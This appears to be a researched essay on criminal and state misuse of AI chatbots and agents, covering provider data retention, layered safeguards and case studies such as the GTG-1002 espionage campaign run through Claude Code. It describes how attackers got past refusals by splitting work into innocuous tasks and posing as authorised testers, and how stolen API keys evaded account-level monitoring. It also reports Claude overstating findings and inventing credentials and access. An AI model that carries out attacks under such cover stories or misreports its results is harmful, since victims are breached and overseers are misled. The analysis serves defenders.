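# Malicious uses of AI chatbots: hacking assistance, leaked queries and automated political influence

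## What a chatbot does with a question, and the risks seen in 2023

A large language model (LLM) is a program that produces text, including computer code, in response to text. Developers train it on an enormous amount of writing, much of it from the open internet. A chatbot is a service that lets people converse with an LLM. OpenAI's ChatGPT, released in late 2022, made chatbots popular, and Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini work similarly.

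Criminals and state hackers use chatbots to help them break into computer systems. Political operators use them to write for fake accounts, and some security services use them for surveillance. Ordinary users face a separate danger, because the company that runs a chatbot (the provider) stores the private text they type, and someone may steal it, publish it by mistake or demand it in court. How serious these risks become depends a good deal on where a prompt goes after the user sends it and whether the model only writes or can also act.

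### Where a prompt goes

A prompt, or query, is whatever a user or a program sends to the model. Suppose a user types a question about a blood test into ChatGPT on a phone. The app encrypts the text and sends it over the internet to the provider, where software decrypts it. Encryption keeps people along the route from reading the question, but it can't hide it from the provider, because the model works on plain text. Another company may also be involved in decryption. OpenAI tells developers that it uses a service from Cloudflare, a network firm, to decrypt requests sent to its dedicated US and European addresses.

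Next the software combines the question with other text, such as the provider's standing instructions, the earlier turns of the conversation and any document the user has attached. The model uses all of this text to calculate how likely each possible next fragment is. The calculation relies on billions of numerical settings, learned in training, that capture which words tend to follow which others. The software picks a fragment, adds it to the text and repeats the calculation until the answer is complete. It then sends the answer back to the phone, and a copy of the exchange is normally stored under the user's account.

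Nothing in that sequence changes the model's settings. A secret that one person types in the morning therefore cannot pass through the model into a stranger's answer that afternoon. Two technical directors at the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC), the government's cyber security agency, made this point early on, against a common worry of the time: David C and Paul J, in *ChatGPT and large language models*, a blog post of 14 March 2023. (The agency gave only the initials of their surnames.)

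Many chatbots now appear to learn from their users because they can carry personal details from one chat to the next. *User Privacy and Large Language Models* (King, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) examined the privacy policies of six US developers and found that Google, Meta, Microsoft and OpenAI offered such features. These typically save notes to a user's account and add them to that user's later prompts, without changing the model itself.

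The exposure comes from the stored copy, which the provider can read, keep and use to train a later model. OpenAI's March 2026 policy, *How your data is used to improve model performance*, allows the company to train on chats from its consumer services unless the user opts out. By default, it does not train on business customers' data. King and colleagues concluded that all six developers appeared to train on consumer chats by default. They inferred this for Amazon from a notice in the chatbot's window, because the company's written policies did not address it. Until September 2025, when it reversed its default, Anthropic trained only on the chats of users who had opted in.

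Deleting a chat only partly removes it. Anthropic explains in *How long do you store my data?* that a deleted chat stays in any model already trained on it. The company says it deletes the chat from its storage within 30 days. It may keep de-identified chats for up to five years if the user allows training, and it keeps chats that its automated systems flag as rule-breaking for up to two years. It can keep the scores those systems assign for seven years. OpenAI also promises deletion within 30 days, except for copies it has already de-identified and anything it must keep for security or legal reasons. It may also keep a copy of "temporary" chats, which never appear in a user's history, for 30 days.

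People read some of this material. OpenAI says authorised staff and contractors may open a chat for four reasons: to investigate abuse or a security incident, to help a user or fix a fault, to handle legal matters, and to improve its models unless the user has opted out. Removing the name from a transcript may do little to protect its author. King and colleagues cite an investigation in which contract workers who reviewed chats for Meta told reporters that they routinely saw identifying details, and the reporters identified at least one person from the chat data.

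### A chatbot advises, an agent acts

A plain chatbot only produces text. An agent is a model that developers have connected to tools so that it can carry out steps itself. The model writes a request, such as to open a file or run a program. Ordinary software executes the request and returns the result as a new prompt, and the model then writes the next request. The Australian Cyber Security Centre's *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (2026), which the NCSC and four other agencies co-wrote, lists the model, tools, external data sources, memory and planning among the usual parts of such a system.

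In *The 2025 AI Agent Index*, Staufer, Feng and colleagues (2026) point out that a chatbot often causes harm when a person acts on its output, for example by deploying malicious code it wrote, whereas an agent can hack a website directly. To be included in their index, a product had to work with little supervision, break a broad goal into smaller ones, change things in its surroundings and adapt to new tasks. In practice, they required it to be able to use tools at least three times without human help and have write access to a computer, which is a fairly low bar. Twelve of the 30 products that met it were chat applications with tools added, including ChatGPT Agent and Anthropic's programming tool Claude Code, so the same product can both give advice and act.

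An attacker who gets only advice still has to understand it, notice the mistakes and carry it out. An agent does much of that work. It also leaves more evidence, because every result goes back to the model as a prompt, so a provider that hosts the model receives an almost step-by-step record of the break-in.

### Refusals, classifiers and account bans

Providers defend against misuse by training refusals into the model, running classifiers alongside it, and detecting and disrupting misuse later. OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026), published before the release of its GPT-6 Astra model, describes these three defenses, and Anthropic's *Building safeguards for Claude* (2025) describes a similar arrangement.

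A refusal is the model's own decision, learned in training, not to do what a prompt asks. The model bases that decision almost entirely on the text in the bundle. It can't independently check who is typing or whether the stated purpose is true, and it normally can't see what the same person asked from a different account. Within those limits, training can make refusals much more reliable. Jailbreaks are prompts written to get past a refusal. OpenAI tested Astra on jailbreaks that sought forbidden help with cyberattacks, and it refused 91.5% of them, compared with 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. Astra still did not refuse about one in twelve, and attackers can try more than once.

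A classifier is a separate program that checks prompts or answers for signs of misuse. Anthropic builds its classifiers from versions of Claude and can run several at once, each checking for a different kind of harm. When one detects a likely attempt to produce malware, the system can add instructions to steer the answer away from it or, in a narrow set of cases, stop the answer altogether. The checks have to cover trillions of fragments of text without costing too much or obstructing innocent users. According to SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public*, Anthropic uses a probe to screen the Fable model's internal activity while it processes text, and a second classifier to make the final decision on whatever the probe flags. The main advantage of a classifier is that it can catch a request the model itself would have answered, but a system that judges each exchange separately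 will miss a harmful job whose parts all look harmless.

The last layer is the provider's investigators and account bans, and only at this layer does anyone look at activity across weeks and across users. Anthropic summarizes individual exchanges and then analyses the summaries for each account, which reveals conduct that looks like a violation only in aggregate. The company gives the example of automated influence operations, which try to sway opinion while hiding who is behind them. Its staff also compare account activity with outside reports and monitor hacker forums. Anthropic's *Platform Security* records 1.1 million accounts banned in the second half of 2024 for violations of every kind, and 1,500 successful appeals out of 36,000. A ban usually comes after at least some of the harm, and a banned user may try to return under a new name.

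This last layer requires storing prompts, which conflicts with privacy. Some business customers have zero data retention agreements, under which the provider promises not to keep prompts after answering them. OpenAI's *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) acknowledges that the safety systems compatible with this promise had assessed each interaction separately, while some serious risks appear only across several. Axios' *OpenAI previews zero-retention safety system as Anthropic requires data logs* (2026) reported that Anthropic addressed the same problem by requiring business users of its Fable 5 and Mythos 5 models to accept 30 days of data retention.

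Both companies have since turned to designs that keep the logs in storage the customer controls while automated systems search them for patterns. In the version that Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* describes, warnings go to the customer's staff, and no Anthropic employee needs to look at the logs. This should work well against a thief who has stolen a bank's login, but it looks weaker against a customer who is misusing the chatbot.

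Anyone can download an open-weight model and run it on their own machines, where its maker can't see prompts or close accounts. Of the three defences, only the model's refusals remain, and further training can weaken them.

### The NCSC's warning of March 2023

David C and Paul J wrote their post for security professionals, public bodies and large organisations a few months after ChatGPT's launch. It is a useful baseline because it was early, official and fairly specific.

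Their privacy concern was the provider's store of queries. They thought providers would almost certainly use stored queries to develop their services at some point, and that staff, partners or contractors might read them. A query could be sensitive because of who asked it as well as what it contained, as when a chief executive asks how best to lay off an employee. Several queries under one login could together reveal more than any one of them alone. They thought hackers might steal the store, or it might leak, but that someone was more likely to make it public by accident. A company with a different approach to privacy might also buy the provider. They advised against putting anything sensitive into a public chatbot or asking it anything that would cause trouble if it became public.

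The post expressed less concern about crime. LLMs of the time wrote convincingly whether or not they were right, and handled simple tasks better than complex ones. They could therefore save time for experts, who could check the output. But an expert writing complicated malware would do better to start from scratch than to correct the model's mistakes, and a novice would not know what to correct. This led to the post's best-known judgement, that there was a low risk of a lesser-skilled attacker writing highly capable malware.

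David C and Paul J expected two changes in the near term. Phishing emails, which trick people into giving up passwords or opening harmful files, would become more convincing, especially those from skilled attackers who wrote the victim's language badly. Attackers would also try unfamiliar techniques, particularly once inside a network, where they could ask a chatbot for the next step when stuck. The answer might help them get further, or it might be wrong in a way that exposed them sooner. David C and Paul J noted that in either case the provider would probably also have kept the attacker's queries.

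Computer Weekly's *NCSC warns over AI language models but rejects cyber alarmism* captured the tone of the NCSC's post in its headline. The NCSC limited its reassurance to LLMs "in their current state" and wrote that the balance between writing malware with a model and checking the output would shift as models improved. Strong AI-assisted attacks in 2025 or 2026 would therefore show that this condition no longer held, but not that the judgement was wrong when it was made. The larger gap is in scope, since the post considers only attacks in which a person reads an answer and decides what to do with it, and does not mention agents or politics.

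### An early warning about politics

On 15 January 2023, *The New York Times* published *How ChatGPT Hijacks Democracy*, an essay by Nathan Sanders and the security writer Bruce Schneier, both affiliates of Harvard's Berkman Klein Center. They argued that a chatbot could write millions of letters to newspapers, comments to regulators and social media posts. In their view, it could imitate the work of Russia's Internet Research Agency, a "troll farm" that posted under false identities around the 2016 US election, without needing the agency's hundreds of employees and multimillion-dollar budget.

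Sanders and Schneier knew that bulk automated text was not new. The US Federal Communications Commission had already received automated comments, commonly believed to number at least a million, during its dispute over net neutrality. In 2019 a Harvard undergraduate tested the idea by submitting 1,001 machine-written comments on a Medicaid question. Sanders and Schneier worried more about combining bulk text with targeting. A system able to analyze political networks could identify the legislator with the most leverage over a bill, and a chatbot could then write a message tailored to that person. By their account, precise targeting was the only part of this still missing in early 2023.

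Schneier and Sanders also saw limits. Lobbying takes money and insiders as well as words, so they expected the technology mostly to strengthen those who already had influence, though it might give some lobbying power to people who could never afford a lobbyist. All of this was conjecture and concerned legislatures more than voters.

### Claims to test against the cases

The post and the essay leave five claims that events in 2025 and 2026 can bear out or contradict.

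1. An unskilled person is unlikely to produce highly capable malware with a chatbot's help. What counts as evidence is uplift, meaning how much more an attacker achieves with AI than without it; an attack in which AI merely played some part proves little.
2. Attackers gain mainly in fluency and in techniques new to them, while a person still carries out the work. Agents put the second half of this in doubt.
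3. Stored prompts will get out, and more probably by accident than by theft.
4. The provider's records expose attackers as well as ordinary users. This can hold only if the attacker uses a model that a provider hosts, and only if the provider looks.
5. A chatbot can do a troll farm's work without the staff and the budget. Whether the output then changes anyone's mind is a separate question, on which Sanders and Schneier had no evidence to offer.

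## The espionage campaign run through Claude Code in 2025

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic noticed suspicious use of Claude Code, its programming agent, and spent the next ten days tracing the activity and closing accounts as it found them. On 13 November it published *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), which describes a spying operation by a group that the company labelled GTG-1002 and judged, with high confidence, to be backed by the Chinese state.

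GTG-1002's operators chose the targets and approved the key moves, and Claude Code did most of the rest. The campaign mostly skipped the step described in the NCSC's 2023 post, in which a person reads a chatbot's answer and then decides what to do with it.

The group went after roughly 30 organisations in several countries, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Most attempts failed, and Anthropic confirmed only "a handful" of break-ins. The Wall Street Journal's *Chinese Hackers Used Anthropic’s AI to Automate Cyberattacks* (2025) reports that as many as four attempts succeeded and that the hackers stole sensitive information in some of them. Anthropic did not name the victims. It said the group had not breached the US government, but would not say whether the group had tried.

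### What the operators built

The operators first wrote a program, which Anthropic calls a framework, to run attacks using Claude. A person entered a target. The framework then divided the attack into small jobs, gave each one to a separate copy of Claude, and used the results to set the next jobs. It kept track of progress, so an attack could pause and resume days later. Claude used its tools through the Model Context Protocol, an open standard for connecting models to other software. Most of these tools were free programs that professional security testers also use, such as network scanners and password crackers.

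Dividing the work also helped the group get past Claude's refusals, because each task looked like routine technical work on its own. The operators falsely claimed to work for legitimate security firms and to be testing defences, which was plausible because companies do hire people to attack their own systems.

The group's persistent activity eventually exposed it. Logan Graham, who runs the Anthropic team that tests models for dangerous abilities, told Congress in December 2025 that the company had detected the campaign within two weeks of the first confirmed attack (House Committee on Homeland Security, *The Quantum, AI, and Cloud Landscape*, 2026). That is fairly quick for an espionage case, and the detection supports the NCSC's point that a provider's records can expose an attacker. But it came too late to stop GTG-1002 from entering some organisations.

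### Who acted at each stage

Anthropic divides the campaign into six stages. Claude's share of the work grew as an attack went on, while the operators kept a few decisions for themselves.

| Stage | Claude | Operators |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing a target | Did almost nothing | Picked the organisation and started the framework |
| Reconnaissance | Mapped the target's systems and looked for weak points, often at several organisations at once | Read the findings and decided whether to attack |
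| Breaking in | Found a flaw, wrote and tested code to exploit it, then used the code | Approved the attack before Claude carried it out |
| Moving through the network | Collected passwords and other credentials and tried them on further systems | Reviewed the credentials and authorised access to the most sensitive systems |
| Taking data | Searched databases, extracted records and sorted them by value to an intelligence service | Approved the final choice of what to take |
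| Keeping records | Wrote up the systems, credentials and data it had found | Used the files to plan further work |

In one worked example, Claude spent one to four hours finding a flaw, preparing an attack and getting in, while the operator spent two to ten minutes reviewing and approving it. In another, Claude worked on a database for two to six hours, and the operator worked for five to twenty minutes. According to Anthropic's plain-language summary of its report, humans made perhaps four to six important decisions per campaign. Jacob Klein, the company's head of threat intelligence, told The Wall Street Journal that operators typically told Claude to continue or stop, or asked it, "Oh, that doesn't look right, Claude, are you sure?"

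Anthropic also found signs that the group passed its access to the networks to other teams after the first round of spying. If it did, closing the Claude accounts alone would not have removed the spies from those networks.

### What "80 to 90 percent" measures

Most news coverage repeated Anthropic's estimate that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the work. Anthropic based this estimate on the pace, volume and pattern of the requests. At the busiest times Claude made several requests a second, which no human team could match. The company had first announced "thousands of requests per second", but corrected this the next day to thousands of requests in total, often several per second.

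The estimate covers tactical work, the many small steps of an attack in progress. It probably leaves out building the framework, which Klein described in CyberScoop's *China’s ‘autonomous’ AI-powered hacking campaign still required a ton of human work* as the hardest part and the one that took the most human labour. He added that the company had not called the operation fully automatic because it still needed a human operator. The share of steps is also a poor measure of importance, because approving an attack on a government agency takes a few minutes but matters more than an hour of scanning.

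Anthropic's preliminary estimate that one operator with Claude did the work of a ten-person team is a more useful figure for judging uplift. Graham gave this estimate to the House Committee on Homeland Security, and Klein gave CyberScoop a similar one. By this account, Claude reduced the number of people needed. A state intelligence service could presumably have found ten hackers anyway, so the campaign is better evidence of how many targets such a service can attack at once than of whether a beginner could attack any of them.

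### False findings

In its full report, Anthropic says that Claude frequently overstated its findings and occasionally made data up. Some of the credentials it supplied did not work, and some of its "critical discoveries" were already public. Klein told The Wall Street Journal that Claude sometimes reported having access to an internal system when it had none.

The operators therefore had to check results before acting on them, which took back some of the time they had saved. Anthropic considers this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The pauses for approval in the table above were partly quality control, and an attacker who removed them would have spent more time trying passwords that didn't work.

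Anthropic published no error rate, so it is hard to say how much the errors hindered the attackers. It writes that they needed "careful validation of all claimed results", yet the reviews in its examples last twenty minutes at most. Perhaps most results were easy to check, such as whether a password worked, or the operators may have missed many errors. Toby Murray, a computer scientist at the University of Melbourne, suggested in *An AI lab says Chinese-backed bots are running cyber espionage attacks* (2025) that false results might explain why the group succeeded against so few of its targets. But human hackers also fail often, and nobody has shown how many of the same 30 organisations a conventional team would have breached.

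### One criminal and at least 17 organisations

A few months earlier, a single criminal had used Claude Code for extortion. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (August 2025) calls this person GTG-2002. In about a month, the criminal targeted at least 17 organisations, including hospitals and other healthcare providers, emergency services, government bodies and religious institutions. The criminal stole their data and threatened to publish it, whereas ordinary ransomware encrypts a victim's files and demands money to unlock them. The demands ranged from $75,000 to more than $500,000 in Bitcoin.

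Claude Code scanned thousands of internet-facing devices for weak points, helped to break into networks and collected credentials. It wrote malware, and disguised it when security programs might have detected it. It then sorted the stolen files by how they could be used to make money. It used the victims' financial records to work out how much each could pay, and wrote ransom notes with details specific to each victim, including the regulations a leak would violate. The notes set deadlines of 48 to 72 hours.

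The criminal had given Claude a file of standing instructions that included preferred methods and a cover story about authorised security testing. In response, Anthropic closed the accounts and started work on a classifier for this kind of activity. GTG-1002 used much the same cover story and was active by mid-September, so any protection in place by then did not stop it at the outset.

Anthropic presents GTG-1002 as an escalation because the extortionist had directed the work much more closely. That seems true of the individual steps, but the extortionist left more of the judgement to Claude, which helped decide which data to steal, how to frighten each victim and how much money to demand. GTG-1002's operators let Claude run for hours but made the main decisions themselves. Either arrangement can be called "autonomous", and a single percentage doesn't distinguish between them.

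The victim counts are also hard to compare. Anthropic describes the 17 organisations in the extortion case as potentially affected, while the handful of break-ins in the espionage case were confirmed. The extortionist could also target whatever the scans turned up, whereas spies usually want particular organisations, which may be well defended.

Neither case is strong evidence against the NCSC's judgement about unskilled attackers. GTG-1002 had money and staff, and the extortionist already knew enough to write detailed instructions on how to attack a network. A better counterexample is a ransomware seller described in Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), a shorter account of the August cases. This person had only basic coding skills and appeared unable to write or repair the essential parts of the software without Claude, yet sold packages to other criminals for $400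 to $1,200. Whether the packages amounted to "highly capable malware" depends on how well they worked against real victims.

### The dispute over the evidence

Security researchers began criticising the November report within a day, mainly because outsiders could not check it. Investigators who describe a break-in usually publish indicators of compromise, traces such as internet addresses and file fingerprints that other organisations can look for in their own networks, but Anthropic published none. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher quoted by CyberScoop, wrote that the report therefore contained no actionable intelligence. The Stack's *Backlash over Anthropic AI cyberattack paper mounts* adds that the company did not name any of the tools, and quotes a security specialist known as djnn who thought the paper "smells like bullshit".

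Klein replied that Anthropic had shared indicators privately with technology firms, research labs and other organisations with which it had agreements, and did not want to release them to the general public. This helped defenders at those organisations, but a chemical company without such an agreement had no way to find out whether GTG-1002 had targeted it, and independent researchers had no way to test the 80 to 90 percent figure.

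The Stack compared Anthropic's report unfavourably with one from October 2025 by Volexity, a security firm, about another group that it linked to China. Volexity had only the traces left by the attackers, but it published its indicators. It inferred the use of a language model from signs such as the pace of the campaign and some nonsensical decisions. Anthropic had much better evidence, because it had the prompts, but showed less of it. The ransom notes in its August report are also simulations that its staff wrote.

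Jen Easterly, a former head of the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency, credited Anthropic for disclosing the attacks but wrote on LinkedIn that outsiders did not know which tasks AI had really sped up and which ordinary tools could have done as well. She also wanted to know how often people had to step in and how reliable the output had been. Anthropic's report gives some information on both, but no counts.

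### Known tools, a willing model and a company with something to sell

Beaumont also objected that the techniques were off the shelf and that defenders could already detect them. Anthropic had already said that the group relied overwhelmingly on open-source tools and wrote its own code to connect them. Graham told the House Committee on Homeland Security that his company had seen no new methods of attack. The two sides disagree about whether automating familiar methods matters.

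I think it does, and one of the critics gave a reason. Daniel Card, a security professional, called the report a "marketing stunt", according to heise online's *Autonomous AI Cyberattack*. He also complained, in remarks that The Stack quotes, that many organisations neglect basic protections and that attackers still defeat them with simple scripts. Attackers then gain much more from using old techniques on more targets than from inventing new ones. Michael Coates, a former security chief at Twitter, told the same House hearing that organisations took a median of 32 days to fix flaws in devices at the edge of their networks. Attackers can mass-exploit flaws on the US government's list of known dangers in a median of five days.

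In TechRadar's *Experts cast doubt over Anthropic claims that Claude was hijacked*, Dan Tentler, founder of the security company Phobos Group, asked why models would give attackers what they want 90 percent of the time when other users cannot get the same results. But Anthropic's percentage is the share of the work that Claude did, and does not measure how often it refused. The cover story and the divided tasks could also plausibly explain why Claude cooperated. When Murray asked Claude Code outright for a hacking program, it refused, but he pointed out that people had used role-play to get around such refusals since ChatGPT's first days. He instead doubted the account because the attackers seemed to have got more reliable work out of Claude Code than its ordinary users do.

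The critics were also suspicious of Anthropic's motives. Yann LeCun, then chief AI scientist at Meta, a competitor that released open-weight models, accused Anthropic of using dubious studies to frighten politicians into regulating such models out of existence. Anthropic did have an interest in how people read the case. In its report, it advised security teams to adopt AI for defence, which it sells, and Graham later urged Congress to restrict China's access to advanced chips. But if Anthropic had invented the case to advertise its products, it probably would not have written that its safeguards failed and that Claude gave the attackers false passwords. It seems reasonable to accept that the campaign took place roughly as described, and to treat the percentages as estimates from an interested party.

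### Why would Chinese spies use Claude?

Less evidence is available for the attribution to China. Klein told CyberScoop that the group's infrastructure and behaviour overlapped with those of earlier Chinese state hackers and that its targets matched the likely goals of the Ministry of State Security. The operators mostly worked from nine to six, took weekends off and seem to have stopped for a Chinese holiday. The office hours suggest that the hackers had an employer but don't show who it was. Klein said he had further evidence that he could not disclose.

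China's embassy in Washington told The Wall Street Journal that tracing cyberattacks is complex and accused the United States of using the subject to smear China. The foreign ministry said Anthropic had offered no evidence, according to the Washington Examiner's *State-sponsored Chinese hackers used American AI technology to carry out cybercrimes*.

Some researchers found the choice of tool strange because a Chinese intelligence service could run a model privately, where no American company would see its prompts. Tiffany Saade, an AI researcher at Cisco, suggested to CyberScoop that the hackers wanted Anthropic to catch them so that Washington would see what they could do. This is possible, but it fits poorly with Graham's testimony that the group invested heavily in avoiding detection. The hackers may instead have found Claude Code better than the alternatives and accepted the risk, but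 no public evidence establishes why they chose it.

### Ordinary techniques, chained together

In June 2026 Anthropic published an analysis that supports part of what the critics said. *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats* (Guru, Moix and Klein, 2026) compares GTG-1002 with other attackers among 832 accounts that the company had banned. It uses ATT&CK, the US non-profit MITRE's catalogue of hackers' methods, which groups individual techniques under 14 broader tactics, such as gaining access or stealing data.

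GTG-1002 used 30 techniques across 13 tactics. The median attacker in the study used 16 techniques, but dozens of attackers whom the company rated as medium risk had profiles comparable to GTG-1002's, and several rated as low risk used more than 30. A defender who judged attackers by the range of their methods would therefore not have picked out GTG-1002.

Guru and colleagues nevertheless gave it the maximum risk score of 100. They attribute this to the group's use of an agent to chain the stages of an attack together, with Claude carrying out each step and choosing the next based on what it found. The score is weak evidence for that explanation. Anthropic devised it partly to measure how much the model contributed to the harm, so a case the company already considered exceptional for its use of AI was likely to score near the top. The technique counts are more informative because they come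 from a catalogue that Anthropic did not design, and they make the group look fairly ordinary.

ATT&CK, the MITRE catalogue that security teams use to describe attackers to one another, has no entry for an agent that runs a whole attack. Two groups with identical entries may therefore differ greatly in how many people they need and how fast they attack. Anthropic's *What we learned mapping a year’s worth of AI-enabled cyber threats* (2026), a summary of the same work, reports that the company is discussing with MITRE how the catalogue could cover such behaviour.

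Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) reported that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker the company investigated. It also reported that anyone could now download software that reproduces much of the framework, which Klein had called the hardest part. This time the company published indicators of compromise for at least one case, a Russian espionage operation. The attackers in the report range from state services to people working alone, including a hacktivist who ran Claude on stolen API keys.

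## A lone hacktivist against European political parties in 2026

Anthropic reports that a lone French-speaking hacktivist (someone who breaks into computer systems for a cause) targeted 42 organisations in the spring of 2026 and got inside at least 14. The hacktivist, whom Anthropic calls GTG-50029, ran Claude on stolen API keys. The targets were European political parties, news media and think tanks, and the software companies that serve them.

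Anthropic did not name the victims or state their politics, but Euronews' *L'IA d'Anthropic utilisée pour pirater plusieurs organisations d’extrême droite françaises* (2026) and Loupia's *Un hacker français a utilisé Claude pour pirater des dizaines d’organisations* (2026) placed them on the French far right. Paquette's *Comment un hacker a constitué un gigantesque fichier de sympathisants d’extrême droite* (2026) reported that the people targeted included members of a far-right party, a training institute and a discussion forum, as well as subscribers to the magazine *Frontières*. Martin's *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations* (2026) notes that Anthropic did not describe the hacker's motive, so the label "hacktivist" seems to rest mainly on the choice of targets.

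Paquette also left open whether the attacker was one person or a team. Anthropic says it was one person, and it is probably better informed because it could examine the activity on its own service. But the requests were sent with other people's keys, so they are weak evidence of how many people were involved.

### From stolen records to a search engine

The most sensitive theft was from a platform for managing political campaigns. The hacktivist found an exposed part of the platform and used AI agents to query it repeatedly, obtaining about 140,000 records that included people's political opinions. European data protection law gives political opinions special protection, as it does health records and religious beliefs.

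The hacktivist took party membership and donor records, a mailbox of 15,000 messages, payment data and student applications from other victims. Some of the applications were from minors. Anthropic estimates the stolen databases at 12 to 26 gigabytes. At one news outlet, the hacktivist altered the website to collect technical details about thousands of visitors' browsers, and used this access to search for editorial staff's logins. One victim's backups also contained the hacktivist's code, so restoring them would have let the hacktivist back in.

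The hacktivist then built a search engine for the stolen data. It held tens of millions of rows, including national health identifiers and justice system information, and many of the rows came from earlier breaches by other people. The software matched records about the same person across these sources and ranked the results. The hacktivist put it on the dark web, the part of the internet that hides where a site is hosted, and visitors could search by name for people affiliated with the targeted political movement.

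Combining the sources made each of them more dangerous. A membership list shows that a person supports a party, and an unrelated leak may show where that person lives. Similar search engines already existed in France, where people call them "lookups". Baba Aissa (2026), in *Données de Marine Le Pen exposées*, writes that they regularly resurface in the news and that the people who use them run many risks themselves. In this case, unusually, the same person broke into political organisations, built the search engine and published it.

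### What Claude did and what the hacktivist knew

Claude did several jobs that a team would normally divide. The hacktivist used a framework in which a main agent managed others, which explored the targets' systems, reviewed code and checked findings from different AI models. Claude also helped write and debug the attack used in many of the break-ins, which exploited a publicly undocumented flaw in WordPress, a common program for running websites. This work took a single session, which included building a private copy of the software for testing. The attack worked against at least four websites. Anthropic lists the campaign among those in which agents ran for hours or days with little human supervision.

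The search engine is a different kind of contribution, because building it was mostly ordinary software engineering. It needed programs to import the data, put telephone and identity numbers into a common format and rank the results. Any competent developer could do this, but one person working alone would probably take much longer without AI.

Much less is known about the hacktivist's own abilities. Anthropic introduces the case by saying that AI is turning "low-level" hacktivists into advanced persistent threats, the security industry's term for capable groups, often states, that stay inside a network for a long time. But it does not describe any earlier attacks by this person or any task the person had tried and failed to do without AI. It gave better evidence of this kind about the ransomware seller of 2025.

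The hacktivist hid the traffic, checked one model's findings with another and thought to corrupt a victim's backups, which suggests some experience. Claude might have suggested some of that, but it could hardly have supplied everything. Anthropic reports that the campaign ran entirely on stolen keys, so the hacktivist must have obtained the first one before Claude could help, unless another account or AI was involved. Paquette reports that at least one other AI, a Chinese one, helped collect and sort the personal data, so Anthropic's records may cover only part of the work.

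### Why steal an API key?

An API key is a secret code that lets a program use an online service, and the key's owner is billed for that use. Developers sometimes accidentally leave keys in software they publish. The hacktivist built a program to find such keys and check which still worked, and used the working ones to run the campaign for about a month.

The first benefit was free computing power. Agents use a lot of it because they send many prompts, often with a long record of what has happened so far. A campaign against 42 organisations could run up a large bill, which in this case went to the owners of the keys.

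The keys also disguised the hacktivist's requests to Anthropic as those of legitimate customers. The software switched between several keys, so its requests mixed with the owners' normal traffic and no single account showed the whole campaign. This is a serious problem for a provider that looks for misuse account by account. Closing an account cuts off an innocent customer, and the name and payment details on the account lead investigators to that customer instead of the hacktivist.

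The NCSC's point about providers' records therefore holds only in part. Anthropic found the campaign in its records and published internet addresses and domains connected with it. It has not published a name, and has disclosed little about the person beyond their language and targets.

### The trade in stolen access

Thieves can also sell stolen keys. Anthropic describes a market in which they collect keys and login sessions from careless developers or infected computers and pass them to brokers. Some criminal groups now steal only these credentials. Fraudulent resellers use the stolen keys to offer cheap access to AI models, replacing each key when its allowance runs out.

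This also affects ordinary users. In *« Merci, Anthropic, vraiment »*, Baba Aissa (2026) describes a Claude user who learned by email that his access was supplying such a market. Anthropic had noticed a wave of hijacked sessions and logged his account out.

Resellers may also cheat their buyers. A Russian- and Ukrainian-speaking group that Anthropic calls GTG-50021 sold discounted access to Claude but secretly sent its customers' prompts to a different model, so the customers had no way of knowing who was reading what they typed. Its software also stole their Anthropic logins, which the group sold to other resellers.

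Another group, GTG-50020, attacked hotel booking and financial technology platforms before turning to AI companies. In one of the earlier intrusions, it took about 26 gigabytes of data and sought $1.5 million to $2.5 million through ransom or a sale. It then tricked one AI company's automated testing system into revealing keys for several providers' models and used them for further attacks. In about four days, it attacked roughly 30 AI companies. The group said it wanted access to a Claude model that Anthropic had not yet released, but it never got it. Anthropic says all the stolen keys in these cases came from its customers' systems and that the attackers did not get into its own.

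The hackers in the report all used Anthropic's Haiku, Sonnet and Opus models. The company found no hacking on its stronger Fable and Mythos models, which have more safeguards against it. A stolen key to a model with fewer restrictions would be more useful to an attacker than one that only saves money.

### Did AI replace skill or multiply it?

Anthropic generalizes from its cases that "sophisticated attacks no longer require sophisticated attackers." CyberScoop's *AI lets small actors run state-level hacking campaigns, Anthropic report finds* presents this as the end of the skill advantage state hackers had over lone criminals. David Agranovich, who founded Meta's threat-disruption team and now works at Google, agreed in remarks that Martin quotes. He compared AI with the commercial spyware industry, which also gave state-level abilities to customers who could never have built them.

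The conclusion could mean that AI supplies knowledge an attacker lacks, or that it lets a capable attacker do more in the same time. Only the first interpretation would contradict the NCSC's 2023 judgement about unskilled attackers. Three other cases in the report help to distinguish between the two.

#### Russian-aligned spies

GTG-20006 is the clearest example of AI multiplying existing skill, because its operators were professionals before they used Claude. Anthropic found their activity consistent with Midnight Blizzard, a group that Western intelligence agencies attribute to Russia's foreign intelligence service. Microsoft had separately linked part of the same activity, an operation against hotel guests, to a branch of that group.

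They targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and the rest of Europe, including some that appeared only in their plans or early scouting. They copied the mailboxes of at least two makers of drone parts. They also broke into at least three companies that run hotel Wi-Fi and redirected guests' traffic to their own servers, where they tried to infect the devices of people connected with Ukraine. They took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in North Africa.

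AI did much of the work of maintaining GTG-20006's malware. Normally, once security software can recognise a piece of malware, the attackers have to spend time rebuilding it. GTG-20006 had agents that watched for detection, then altered and rebuilt the malware until the software no longer recognised it. The human operators mainly adjusted the agents' instructions. Anthropic concludes that the burden has shifted back to defenders, "at least in theory". That qualification is fair, because Anthropic published no figures on how often the rebuilt malware succeeded.

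AI may still have replaced a specialist for some of the work. After stealing software for a drone's vision system, the group spent several days using Claude to work out the system's design, its parts and suppliers, and details of an unannounced product. An intelligence service could presumably find an engineer to do this, but perhaps not right away.

#### Undergraduates in Changsha

GTG-10007 is weaker evidence for Anthropic's conclusion than it sounds, because its two undergraduate members weren't beginners. They were studying computing and communications. One had been an intern at the Chinese security company Sangfor and was interviewing for an offensive hacking job at another, QiAnXin. CyberScoop attributes the group's attack code to "two Chinese undergraduates", but Anthropic describes a larger Chinese-speaking group, probably based in Changsha in Hunan province.

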